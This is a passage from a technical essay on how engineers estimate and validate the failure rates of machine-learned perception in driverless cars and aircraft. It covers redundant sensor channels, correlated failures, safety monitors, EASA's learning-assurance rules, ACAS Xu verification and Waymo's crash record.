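Engineers can prove this part mathematically without understanding the network. They can also ignore errors smaller than half a metre, and redesign the controller if larger ones are too common. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the chance of an error larger than 0.5 metres is about 6e-7. With a controller that keeps the car within 0.3 metres instead of 0.4, the network can be off by up to 0.6 metres, and the chance of a larger error is about 2e-9.

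Mitra's group has used contracts to prove that lane keeping and automated aircraft landing are safe as long as the network stays within the contract. As of early 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing drones on aircraft carriers, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental airplane.

The weak point is showing that the network stays within the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that engineers check this empirically, by comparing inputs and outputs, because a network depends on its surroundings in such complex ways. Even 30,000 independent images without a violation show only that violations are rarer than one in 10,000. The 2e-9 in the lane example comes from assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but sun glare or an old lane marking could cause large errors far more often. *Towards Unified Probabilistic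 Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore proposes a further check where the system will operate. This check can reveal that the contract doesn't suit local conditions, but confirming a very low rate still takes a lot of data.

Contracts also work better for measurements, such as a car's position in its lane, than for detecting objects. A controller can allow for a lane estimate that is half a metre off, but not for a pedestrian missing from the network's output. The contract would have to require the network to detect every pedestrian within, say, 40 metres, and showing that it fails in fewer than one encounter in 100 million would take the same 300 million encounters.

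## Can redundant sensors and networks reach the target together?

Two perception systems in one car could meet Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours, but only if they almost never miss the same hazard. In the city example, the car can miss at most one hazard in 100 million. Suppose it has two channels, each a complete system with its own sensors and software, and each misses one hazard in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same hazard is:

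1e-4 × 1e-4 = 1e-8

That just meets the requirement. But if 1% of the misses affect both channels, the car misses about one hazard in a million, which is 100 times the allowed rate.

Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. To show a miss rate of 1e-4, each channel would need 30,000 encounters without a miss, or about 90,000 miles of driving, instead of the 900 million miles needed to show 1e-8. Aircraft makers multiply failure probabilities in the same way in their fault trees.

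Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, one sensor misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. After an allowance for luck, the estimated miss rates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The car fails to brake when two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

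0.001 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.003 + 0.002 × 0.003 = 1.1e-5

Supporting the same figure by testing the car as a single unit would take about 100,000 pedestrians, a hundred times as many.

Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first analysis, and data on the 1,000 pedestrians can't confirm it. Even if no two sensors missed the same person, the rule of three would show only that joint misses are rarer than 3 in 1,000, which is about 270 times the calculated rate.

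### Mobileye's argument for separate channels

Mobileye has made the most detailed public case for this approach. In the company's 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sub-systems, each built separately around a different technology. Each classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car acts on the majority result. A sub-system can miss a danger or detect a "ghost", a danger that doesn't exist.

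They don't assume complete independence. If each sub-system makes a given kind of error with probability p, they allow two of them to make it together up to c times as often as chance would predict:

P(both) ≤ c × p × p

Three sub-systems form three pairs, and there are two kinds of error, so the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 6cp². They conclude that to reach 1e-9, engineers need about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to test each sub-system, rather than a billion hours. This figure, like their estimate of 30 billion miles, leaves out the factor of three for 95% confidence.

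With p at 1e-5, the formula gives 1e-9 or less only if c is below about 1.7, so joint errors can be at most about 70% more common than if errors were independent.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from the physics of the sensors that c is small. Radar works well in bad weather, and the metal objects that cause radar errors rarely cause camera errors. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. A sub-system with poor visibility can also slow the car, which reduces the harm from a mistake. These are good reasons to expect fewer shared errors from different sensors than from three cameras. But the paper doesn't measure c, and it is hard to tell from physical reasoning whether c is 1.7 or 10.

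Mobileye later reduced the design to two channels, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar. It has built a development car for each. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are very unlikely to fail at the same moment. He wanted the car to go 50 million hours between crashes, a thousand times his estimate for human drivers.

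In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), Weast, an Intel engineer and Mobileye vice president, set a goal of ten million hours between sensing failures that could cause a crash. Each of two channels would need to achieve only 10,000 hours, which 100 cars could demonstrate in a few months. Multiplying the two channels' figures gives 100 million hours, ten times the goal. Weast estimated that a human driver has an injury crash every 50,000 hours, so each channel alone could be five times worse than a human driver.

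Shashua's estimate for human drivers is also 50,000 hours, based on an average speed of 10 mph and six million injury crashes a year in the United States. Judging by the rates Kalra and Paddock used, six million is closer to the number of all reported crashes. About one reported crash in 160 kills someone, so ten million hours between crashes would mean roughly 1.6 billion hours between deaths, close to Mobileye's 2017 target.

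Mobileye's *True Redundancy* still makes the same argument. It says validation needs tens of thousands of hours of data per channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a car that merges all its sensor data first. But the company's overall target has become less strict. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask that the time between failures be at least as long as for human drivers and, separately, that unreasonable risk be eliminated.

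Separate channels can miss objects that a network combining their data could detect. For example, a pedestrian at dusk may leave only a faint outline in the camera image and a few scattered lidar points. Each channel may treat its own evidence as noise, while a network that receives both could combine them and detect the pedestrian. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz reply in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that a network trained on all sensors at once can come to rely on the ones that are easiest to learn from. They prove this for a small artificial example in which the sensors' errors are independent by construction, so the proof doesn't establish whether real sensors behave that way.

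Weast's multiplication also covers only misses, and it works only if the car brakes whenever either channel detects an obstacle. The two channels' false alarms then add up. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports that letting any one of three sensors trigger braking would triple unnecessary braking. Weast treats false alarms as a comfort problem, provided other drivers keep a safe distance, but not all of them do. A majority vote among three channels reduces both misses and false alarms, which two channels can't do without another rule for settling disagreements.

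### Why rates per hour can't simply be multiplied

Weast's calculation multiplies 1e-4 per hour by 1e-4 per hour to get 1e-8 per hour squared, which has the wrong units for a failure rate. To calculate a failure rate, engineers also need to know how long each failure lasts.

Suppose each channel fails at a rate of λ per hour and each failure lasts d hours. At any moment, the chance that the radar-lidar channel is out of action is about λd, so the camera channel fails during such a period at a rate of λ × λd. It can also happen the other way round, so both channels are down together at a rate of:

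2 × λ² × d

With λ at 1e-4 per hour, the results are:

| How long each failure lasts | Joint failures per hour, if independent |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.6e-12 |
| 1 minute | 3.3e-10 |
| 30 minutes | 1e-8 |
| 10 hours | 2e-7 |

Weast's 1e-8 is right if failures last half an hour. It is far too pessimistic for a network that overlooks something for a second, and 20 times too optimistic for a dirty lens that nobody cleans until the end of a ten-hour shift. Burns and Littlewood point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that if failures had no duration, independent channels would never fail together.

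For missed hazards, it makes more sense to count encounters. At ten encounters an hour, a channel with 1e-4 lasting misses per hour misses one hazard in 100,000. If the misses are independent:

10 × 1e-5 × 1e-5 = 1e-9 joint misses per hour

Repeating the calculation with 108,000 camera frames an hour would give 9e-14 for the same car. This lower figure is wrong because misses in successive frames are not independent.

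Butler and Finelli show how much the assumption of independence contributes to such results. They imagine three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on the answer. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of error per run:

3 × 1e-6 × 1e-6 × 3,600 = 1.1e-8 per hour

Without independence, the same three versions could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1e-2 per hour.

### When both channels miss the same hazard

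Suppose that each channel has 1e-4 lasting misses per hour and that 1% of them affect the other channel too. The joint misses from this cause alone come to:

0.01 × 1e-4 = 1e-6 per hour

The pair can't do better than that, however rarely the remaining misses coincide. Independent misses alone would coincide at a rate of only 1e-9, so a 1% overlap makes the result a thousand times worse. The next table uses the guess from the city example that one lasting miss in 100 kills someone.

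| Share of misses that affect both channels | Joint misses per hour | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1e-5 | 1e-7 |
| 1% | 1e-6 | 1e-8 |
| 0.1% | 1e-7 | 1e-9 |
| 0.01% | 1e-8 | 1e-10 |

On these assumptions, two channels could meet the EU's indicative figure of 1e-7 even if they shared a tenth of their misses. To meet Mobileye's target, they could share only one miss in 1,000. Redundancy therefore looks much more promising for the moderate targets than for the strictest one.

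Improving both channels reduces joint misses less than it would if the channels failed independently. If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable, but each still misses 1% of the cases the other misses, joint misses fall by a factor of ten rather than a hundred. Adding a third channel doesn't help against a cause that makes all three fail.

The 2017 formula can express this too, but only with a much larger c. If each channel misses one hazard in 100,000, a 1% overlap makes joint misses 1,000 times as common as they would be by chance, so c is 1,000. For a given overlap, c rises as the channels improve, so engineers can't use a value measured on poor channels for good ones.

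Channels can fail together without sharing any hardware or software. Suppose each misses one hazard in 10,000 on average, but all the misses happen in the hardest 1% of encounters, such as those in heavy rain at night. In those encounters, each channel misses one hazard in 100. Even if the misses are independent of each other within that group, the overall chance of a joint miss is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1e-6

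That is a hundred times the 1e-8 obtained by multiplying the averages. Engineers can reduce the problem by choosing sensors that find different conditions difficult, which is why they pair cameras with radar. But different sensors don't protect against errors that arise because two channels may use the same map or learn from labels that leave out the same unusual object.

### An experiment with 27 programs

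Software engineers studied mistakes shared between programs long before self-driving cars. Some hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of a program from the same specification, the versions would fail independently and a vote among them would remove nearly all the errors.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program. Butler and Finelli summarise the results. The versions ran on a million inputs and failed on an average of 7 in every 10,000. There are 351 ways to choose two versions out of 27, so if all had failed independently at the average rate, the expected number of coinciding failures would have been:

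351 × 0.0007 × 0.0007 × 1,000,000 = 172

Coincident failures were much more common than independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. This is probably because a case that misleads one careful programmer will often mislead another.

Researchers argued over the credibility of such experiments, although other studies also found that versions did not fail independently. Butler and Finelli note that an experiment produces useful data only if the programs fail fairly often, so the results don't directly measure how very reliable programs behave.

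Burns and Littlewood note that groups of three versions with a majority vote were still considerably more reliable on average than single versions in the experiment. They also cite aircraft flight controls and railway signalling, where some systems with diverse software have proved very reliable in service. Diversity helps, but nobody can calculate how much by multiplying the failure rates of the separate versions.

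Neural networks seem to have the same problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained several networks to do the same recognition task and found that their errors were correlated, even when the networks had different architectures and separate training data. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional handwritten digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the savings in testing that independent errors would allow.

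The experiment is weak evidence about how often a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel would fail together. Handwritten digits are very different from traffic, and radar differs from a camera far more than two views of one digit differ from each other. The experiment does support Mobileye's decision to separate channels by sensor type instead of giving several networks the same images.

### Can testers confirm independence?

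Butler and Finelli argue that no practical test can confirm independence at very low failure rates. Suppose three versions of a program each fail at 1e-5 per hour. If they were independent, coincident failures would occur at about 3e-10 per hour. If the true rate were 1e-7 per hour, a 100-year test would have only about an 8% chance of revealing a coincident failure. Engineers who saw none might reasonably conclude that the versions were independent, and they would underestimate the rate of coincident failures by a factor of about 300.

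The same problem affects Mobileye's shorter tests. Suppose both channels run on the same cars for 30,000 hours and neither fails. By the rule of three, each channel's failure rate is below 1e-4 per hour. The test puts the same limit on joint failures but can't show that they are any rarer, so the channels could still share every failure.

Testers therefore have to count joint misses directly. Under the table's assumptions, the EU's figure allows 1e-5 joint misses per hour. Confirming that the rate is this low takes 300,000 hours without a joint miss, or 9 million miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in little more than two weeks. Mobileye's target allows 1e-7 per hour, which takes 900 million miles to confirm. A car with a single perception system would need the same distance, so the second channel doesn't shorten this test, although it may make the car much safer.

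Joint misses are also hard to notice. The car's records show a disagreement when only one channel detects a pedestrian, but they show nothing unusual when both channels miss. Testers can discover a joint miss only through a safety driver, a separate set of labels or a collision.

Mobileye can learn a great deal about its camera channel by testing the software offline on recordings from billions of miles of customers' driving, far more than a test fleet could collect. But unless the recording car also carried the radar and lidar, nobody can tell whether the radar and lidar channel would have missed the same objects as the camera.

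### A simple monitor beside a complex driver

Engineers can let one complex channel drive the car and add a simple safety monitor, of the kind Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggested, instead of a second complex channel.

Burns and Littlewood give a formula for such a pair. They take the failure rate of the complex channel and the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail:

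failure rate of the pair ≤ failure rate of the complex channel × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

If the complex channel fails at 1e-4 per hour and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the pair's expected failure rate is at most 1e-7 per hour. The two numbers can be multiplied because, given the complex channel's failure rate, knowing that the monitor is flawed doesn't change the channel's chance of failing in any given hour. The calculation also assumes, pessimistically, that a flawed monitor fails every time the complex channel does.

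The result is an average over the engineers' uncertainty. If every car in a fleet has the same monitor, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them ever fails this way and a 0.1% chance that all of them may fail this way at a rate of up to 1e-4 per hour.

Burns and Littlewood worked this out for software that must finish its calculations before a deadline. For a simple program with good analysis tools, they think a probability of imperfection below one in 1,000 is reasonable, and perhaps below one in 10,000. Their examples show why it is difficult to claim a lower probability. In 1994, researchers published a proof about message timing on the data network used in many cars, and engineers relied on the proof for at least 20 million vehicles. In 2007, others found a flaw in it, though the flaw apparently caused no missed deadlines.

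Perception makes such a claim much harder to defend. Engineers can prove that a monitor correctly calculates whether a planned path comes too close to any object on a list, but they can't prove that the list is complete. A lidar monitor that brakes for anything solid ahead is easier to check than a network that identifies pedestrians, because it only has to detect that something is there. It still has to distinguish a person from spray or a blowing plastic bag, and simpler rules cause more unnecessary braking.

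*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner, the software that chooses the car's path, with a fallback layer that replaces unsafe paths. In simulation, the fallback cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. The drop in collisions is large for one component, but it makes them only 20 times rarer.

The fallback in *SafetyNet* takes over when, for example, the planned path would leave the road or hit another road user whose movements the software has predicted. Such a check depends on perception. If the car never detected a pedestrian, the monitor has no predicted movement to compare with the path and will approve a path straight through the person.

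Suppose the planner chooses a dangerous path at a rate of 1e-4 per hour, perception misses a hazard at 1e-6 per hour, and a monitor with the same perception catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous paths. The remaining rate is:

1e-4 × 0.001 + 1e-6 = 1.1e-6 per hour

The monitor makes the car almost a hundred times safer, but even a perfect one would leave the 1e-6 from perception. Reducing the perception part requires a monitor with its own sensors and its own way of interpreting their data. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) makes avoiding common-cause failures between the driving channel and its supervisor a design principle. It also notes that safety reports from General Motors and Waymo described duplicated systems but gave little detail on how the cars resolved disagreements between the duplicates.

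Stopping the car whenever the monitor is triggered can cause other problems. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes tests in which faults simultaneously affected two channels' models of the car's surroundings. Adding a third channel, even a limited one, clearly improved the car's ability to keep driving. A monitor that used Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules couldn't keep the car in service in tests where an object stayed in front of the car. Its interventions also required braking at 8 m/s², hard enough to endanger a car following too closely.

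Mobileye now combines a monitor with a backup system in a design it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. It uses this design where a vote may not produce a majority, for instance when three systems each locate the lane in a different place. The Guardian checks the Primary system's answer, and if it rejects that answer, the car uses the Fallback's.

As with a majority vote, the car gets a wrong answer whenever two of the three systems make an error. If the Primary and the Guardian are both wrong, the Guardian accepts a bad answer. If the Fallback and either of the others are wrong, the car switches to a bad replacement. Suppose each system makes an error in one of every 1,000 decisions. If the errors are independent:

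3 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 3e-6

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the combined error rate scales with the square of the individual rates, again assuming independence. If 1% of the Primary's errors also make the Guardian fail, they alone add 1e-5, more than three times the calculated total. A Guardian that checks the Primary's output against the same camera images could easily share more than 1% of its errors.

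## What do aviation authorities ask of a learned component?

For now, EASA, the European regulator, accepts a machine-learned component only if the worst it could cause is a "major" failure condition, which may occur at up to about 1e-5 per flight hour. This excludes components whose failure could destroy an airplane. The developer must show that the training data cover the conditions the component will meet. Where the safety assessment uses numbers, the developer must also estimate how often the trained model fails, an estimate aviation has never required for ordinary software.

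These conditions come from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), usually called Issue 02 of its concept paper. The paper is not binding law, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules were not written for.

### Authority and severity

EASA first classifies a system by how much authority people hand over to it.

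| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information, and a person decides | A display that marks other aircraft |
| 1B | The system suggests a decision, and a person makes it | A suggested radio frequency |
| 2A | The system acts, and a person can override it at any time | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | The system shares tasks with a person and makes some decisions | A virtual co-pilot |
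| 3A | The system decides, and a person steps in only after an alert | One operator supervising many drones |
| 3B | The system decides and acts with nobody involved | A drone that flies without supervision |

Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. Even a Level 1 failure can be severe, because a pilot who believes a false reading on a display can crash. EASA therefore classifies severity separately, using aviation's existing assurance levels, which run from A for catastrophic failure conditions to E for those with no safety effect. It initially excludes learned components from levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it accepts only level D.

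Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level because an independent part backs it up. EASA does not allow this inside a learned component. It attributes its limits to a lack of operating experience and of agreed ways to meet the hardest objectives at levels A and B, and it plans to review the limits as experience grows.

The network that detects pedestrians for a driverless car would be excluded for two reasons. The car would be at Level 3 because it has no driver to override it, and the network would need assurance level A or B because failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal.

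### Learning assurance

EASA extends development assurance to trained models under the name "learning assurance". Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component meets its requirements and works on new data and under disturbances.

Aviation authorities start with a definition of the component's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in. For a camera that helps a pilot land, this might specify distances, runway types, weather and light. The whole system has a separately defined operational domain and has to stay safe when the learned component receives an input it was not designed for.

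The developers then collect data that represent the domain and check the labels. They train and test the model, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and test it again because the conversion could change its behaviour. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA adds a second V for data and training and calls the result a W-shaped process.

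It is hard to show that the data leave no gaps. One approach EASA suggests, described in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), is to divide the domain into boxes and check each one. Dividing four conditions, such as distance, height, visibility and sun angle, into ten intervals each gives 10,000 boxes, and doing the same with twelve conditions gives a trillion. Engineers can discard impossible combinations, such as bright sun at midnight, but would still need many examples in each remaining box to measure the failure rate there.

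The aircraft also needs a way to detect inputs outside the domain. This is easy for a few numbers, such as speed and altitude, but much harder for images. EASA suggests a second program that flags images unlike the training data. EASA studied this idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned vision systems for aircraft. Once the component is in service, the developer has to keep recording data to check that the original assumptions still hold.

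### What engineers have proved about ACAS Xu

For some networks, engineers can replace part of the testing with mathematical proof. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, which can issue instructions to turn left or right.

Engineers describe an encounter by the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two are closest and the previous advice. They model the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each piece of advice changes the probabilities of what happens next. They solve the model to score every possible piece of advice in every situation, and store the scores in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation in the table and gives the advice with the best score.

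The table is too big for the aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw version at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. A mistake by one of these networks could turn an aircraft toward the one it is supposed to avoid.

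Reluplex, a program introduced in 2017, was the first of its kind designed for deep neural networks. Its developers used it to check early ACAS Xu networks against ten properties. One property is that the network must not indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

Each node in these networks passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once we know which nodes are passing on their inputs, the network reduces to linear equations. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, dividing the problem into cases where necessary. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Testing could not show this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

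Verification is difficult because a network with 300 nodes can have up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive nodes. Reluplex can rule out large groups of these combinations at once, but the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues cite a later comparison of verification tools, which found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

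A network could satisfy all ten properties and still advise a left turn where the table has a right turn. The proofs also assume that the aircraft's sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly, and they cover individual pieces of advice, not a whole encounter. Other researchers have since proved that simplified open-source versions avoid near collisions over a whole encounter, under assumptions about how both aircraft move. The aircraft may collide despite these proofs if those assumptions, or the ones behind the table, are wrong.

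### Storing the network's mistakes

For the simplified versions, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center ran the networks on every entry in the table and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the computer checks these corrections first and uses the network only if the situation isn't among them. They call the combination a safety net.

| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
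|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks and corrections | 5 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

The turning networks alone are wrong for about one entry in 290, and a list of corrections makes them match the table everywhere. A less accurate network would also match the table once corrected, but it would need a longer list of corrections.

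This also meets one of EASA's hardest objectives. Developers are supposed to bound how much worse a model will do on new data, but the generalisation bounds from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. Here the team tested every entry, so there are no new data.

The guarantee applies only to the table entries, and real aircraft are almost always between entries, so the computer uses the nearest one. The turning table has 41 directions. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the nearest one can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of almost 800 feet. An earlier safety net avoided this problem by verifying 304,000 continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

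In the simplified turning system, both aircraft also fly at a fixed 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of the full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 for each of their turning networks.

The method needs a complete table of right answers, which doesn't exist for camera images. Even at 32 by 32 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^2466 possible images, far too many to list and label by whether they show a runway.

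### From a test score to a failure rate

Many developers nevertheless want to use cameras. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller, 2025) lists visual landing, runway incursions and the detection of other aircraft among the uses under study. EASA and Daedalean studied a visual landing guidance system in which a neural network locates the runway in camera images.

For such a system, EASA wants the safety assessment to use the model's measured performance. The developer first defines what counts as a failure, for example a dangerously wrong runway position. The developer then measures how often this happens, adds a margin for worse performance on new data, and works out how many of the errors the conventional software around the network will catch. The resulting estimate of the failure probability must be conservative. The permitted probability depends on the severity class, as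 it does for other equipment.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a network misplaces the runway in 2 of 10,000 test approaches. By the Poisson formula, the 95% upper limit is:

6.3 ÷ 10,000 = 6.3e-4 per approach

A monitor compares the result with earlier images and with satellite navigation, and rejects it if they disagree. By the FAA's method for failures that matter in only one phase of flight, the limit per hour is also the limit per approach. The monitor can then miss only the following share of the network's errors:

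| Worst effect of an error | Limit per approach | Share the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1e-5 | 1 in 63 |
| Hazardous | 1e-7 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Catastrophic | 1e-9 | 1 in 630,000 |

By the rule of three, showing that the monitor misses at most one network error in 63 would require about 190 errors, all of them caught. At two errors per 10,000 approaches, collecting that many errors would take almost a million approaches. Testing the complete system would be quicker, since 300,000 approaches without a failure would show that it meets the limit of 1e-5. The separate calculation saves work only if testers can provoke errors, for instance by altering images, and if the monitor catches those errors as reliably as natural ones.

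The same arithmetic shows why level C is a sensible limit. The world's large jets make about 90,000 landings a day, so they fly 300,000 approaches in a little over three days. For a catastrophic failure condition, the test would need 3 billion approaches, or about 90 years of landings by all those jets. EASA doesn't give this as its reason, but the severities it allows for learned components are those for which a developer could realistically measure the failure rate.

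EASA also warns that error rates measured this way are averages, and the rate can be much higher in some conditions, such as low sun. Developers therefore have to look for these conditions and either add protection or forbid the system's use in them. If they use two channels to reduce the failure rate, they have to check that the channels' errors are uncorrelated.

EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is still challenging and needs more research. For now, a developer can follow every step and still disagree with the regulator about whether the final number is conservative.

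### The rules in late 2026

EASA has started to turn its guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which contains proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of it. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace.

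In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal initially limits how critical a learned function can be. It also prohibits safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Developers have to retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change process. This makes clear which version the evidence applies to, but developers still have to show that the new version is no worse.

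The public comment period closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific fields. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists more than a dozen sets of regulations to amend, from airworthiness to air traffic control.

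EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from stated facts and rules) and Level 3, including operations with no person present. A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a further change that would let EASA lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system clearly makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If learned components were still limited to level C, this change could allow their use in some functions whose failure would be hazardous.

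In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours gaining experience with low-risk uses first. The FAA and EASA were still developing guidance for safety-critical uses in July 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

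Both agencies are waiting for an industry standard for learned components, comparable to DO-178C for software. SAE, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. They held an open consultation on the draft in 2025, according to *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft in early October 2026, with publication planned for December 31.

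### Approvals so far

Approvals have come more slowly than EASA expected. In October 2024 its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). He later said a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

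EASA does not appear to have announced that approval since. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) said the industry was exploring AI assistance for pilots, and its list of recent work contained guidance, research and proposed rules but no certified product. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have shown that some learned functions, such as one that classifies runway signs, can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C. Those demonstrations did not include approval for airline service.

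More autonomous systems may take much longer to approve. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

### Too strict or too lax?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their outputs.

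Taken literally, this would exclude Level 2 and most deep neural networks. The association is right that a pilot can't judge a recommendation without knowing the system's limits, but an explanation of one output doesn't establish how often the system is wrong. The ACAS Xu safety net matches its table exactly even though nobody can interpret the networks' individual weights.

The case for looser limits is that strict rules can keep useful equipment out of the cockpit, as the FAA once argued for small airplanes. Suppose pilots fail to see one in 100 aircraft on a converging course, and a learned detector finds nine out of ten of those. Pilots with the detector would then miss only one in 1,000, a tenfold reduction, even though a detector that misses one aircraft in ten would be useless as the only protection.

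This benefit depends on pilots continuing to look out of the window. If they rely on the detector and start to miss one aircraft in five, the two together will miss one in 50, twice as many as the pilots alone did before. If pilots miss one in ten, the combination will be only as safe as they were alone. EASA also worries that people will trust AI too much. To show that the combination is safer, a developer would have to measure pilots' behaviour as well as the detector's errors.

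Existing rules already leave some room for a learned detector that warns pilots. If pilots can fly safely without the detector, losing it may count as only a minor failure condition, with a limit of about 1e-3 per hour. A false warning that leads to a dangerous manoeuvre belongs in a more severe class. The current limits are therefore much less of an obstacle for a warning system than for a network that flies the airplane. Relaxing the limits for such a network would mean accepting a failure rate that nobody has found a practical way to measure.

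## How close have driverless fleets come?

Waymo's driverless cars have had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. Human drivers covering the same distance on the same kinds of streets would have had about 58. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average human driver in the cities where they operate. But 271.3 million miles is too few to tell whether they meet the EU's indicative figure of 1e-7 deaths per hour, and less than 1% of the driving needed to test Mobileye's figure of 1e-9. No other American robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

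### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo compares its rider-only crashes with a human benchmark, which is the number of crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it reports 94.8% fewer than the benchmark, or 55 fewer. The two counts follow from those figures:

55 ÷ 0.948 = 58 (expected from human drivers)

58 − 55 = 3 (Waymo)

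The next table does the same for other kinds of crash. The counts are approximate because Waymo rounds its figures.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

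The last two rows show that pedestrians and cyclists have so far benefited at least as much as everyone else, so there is no sign yet that automated cars are reducing total harm while shifting risk to people outside them.

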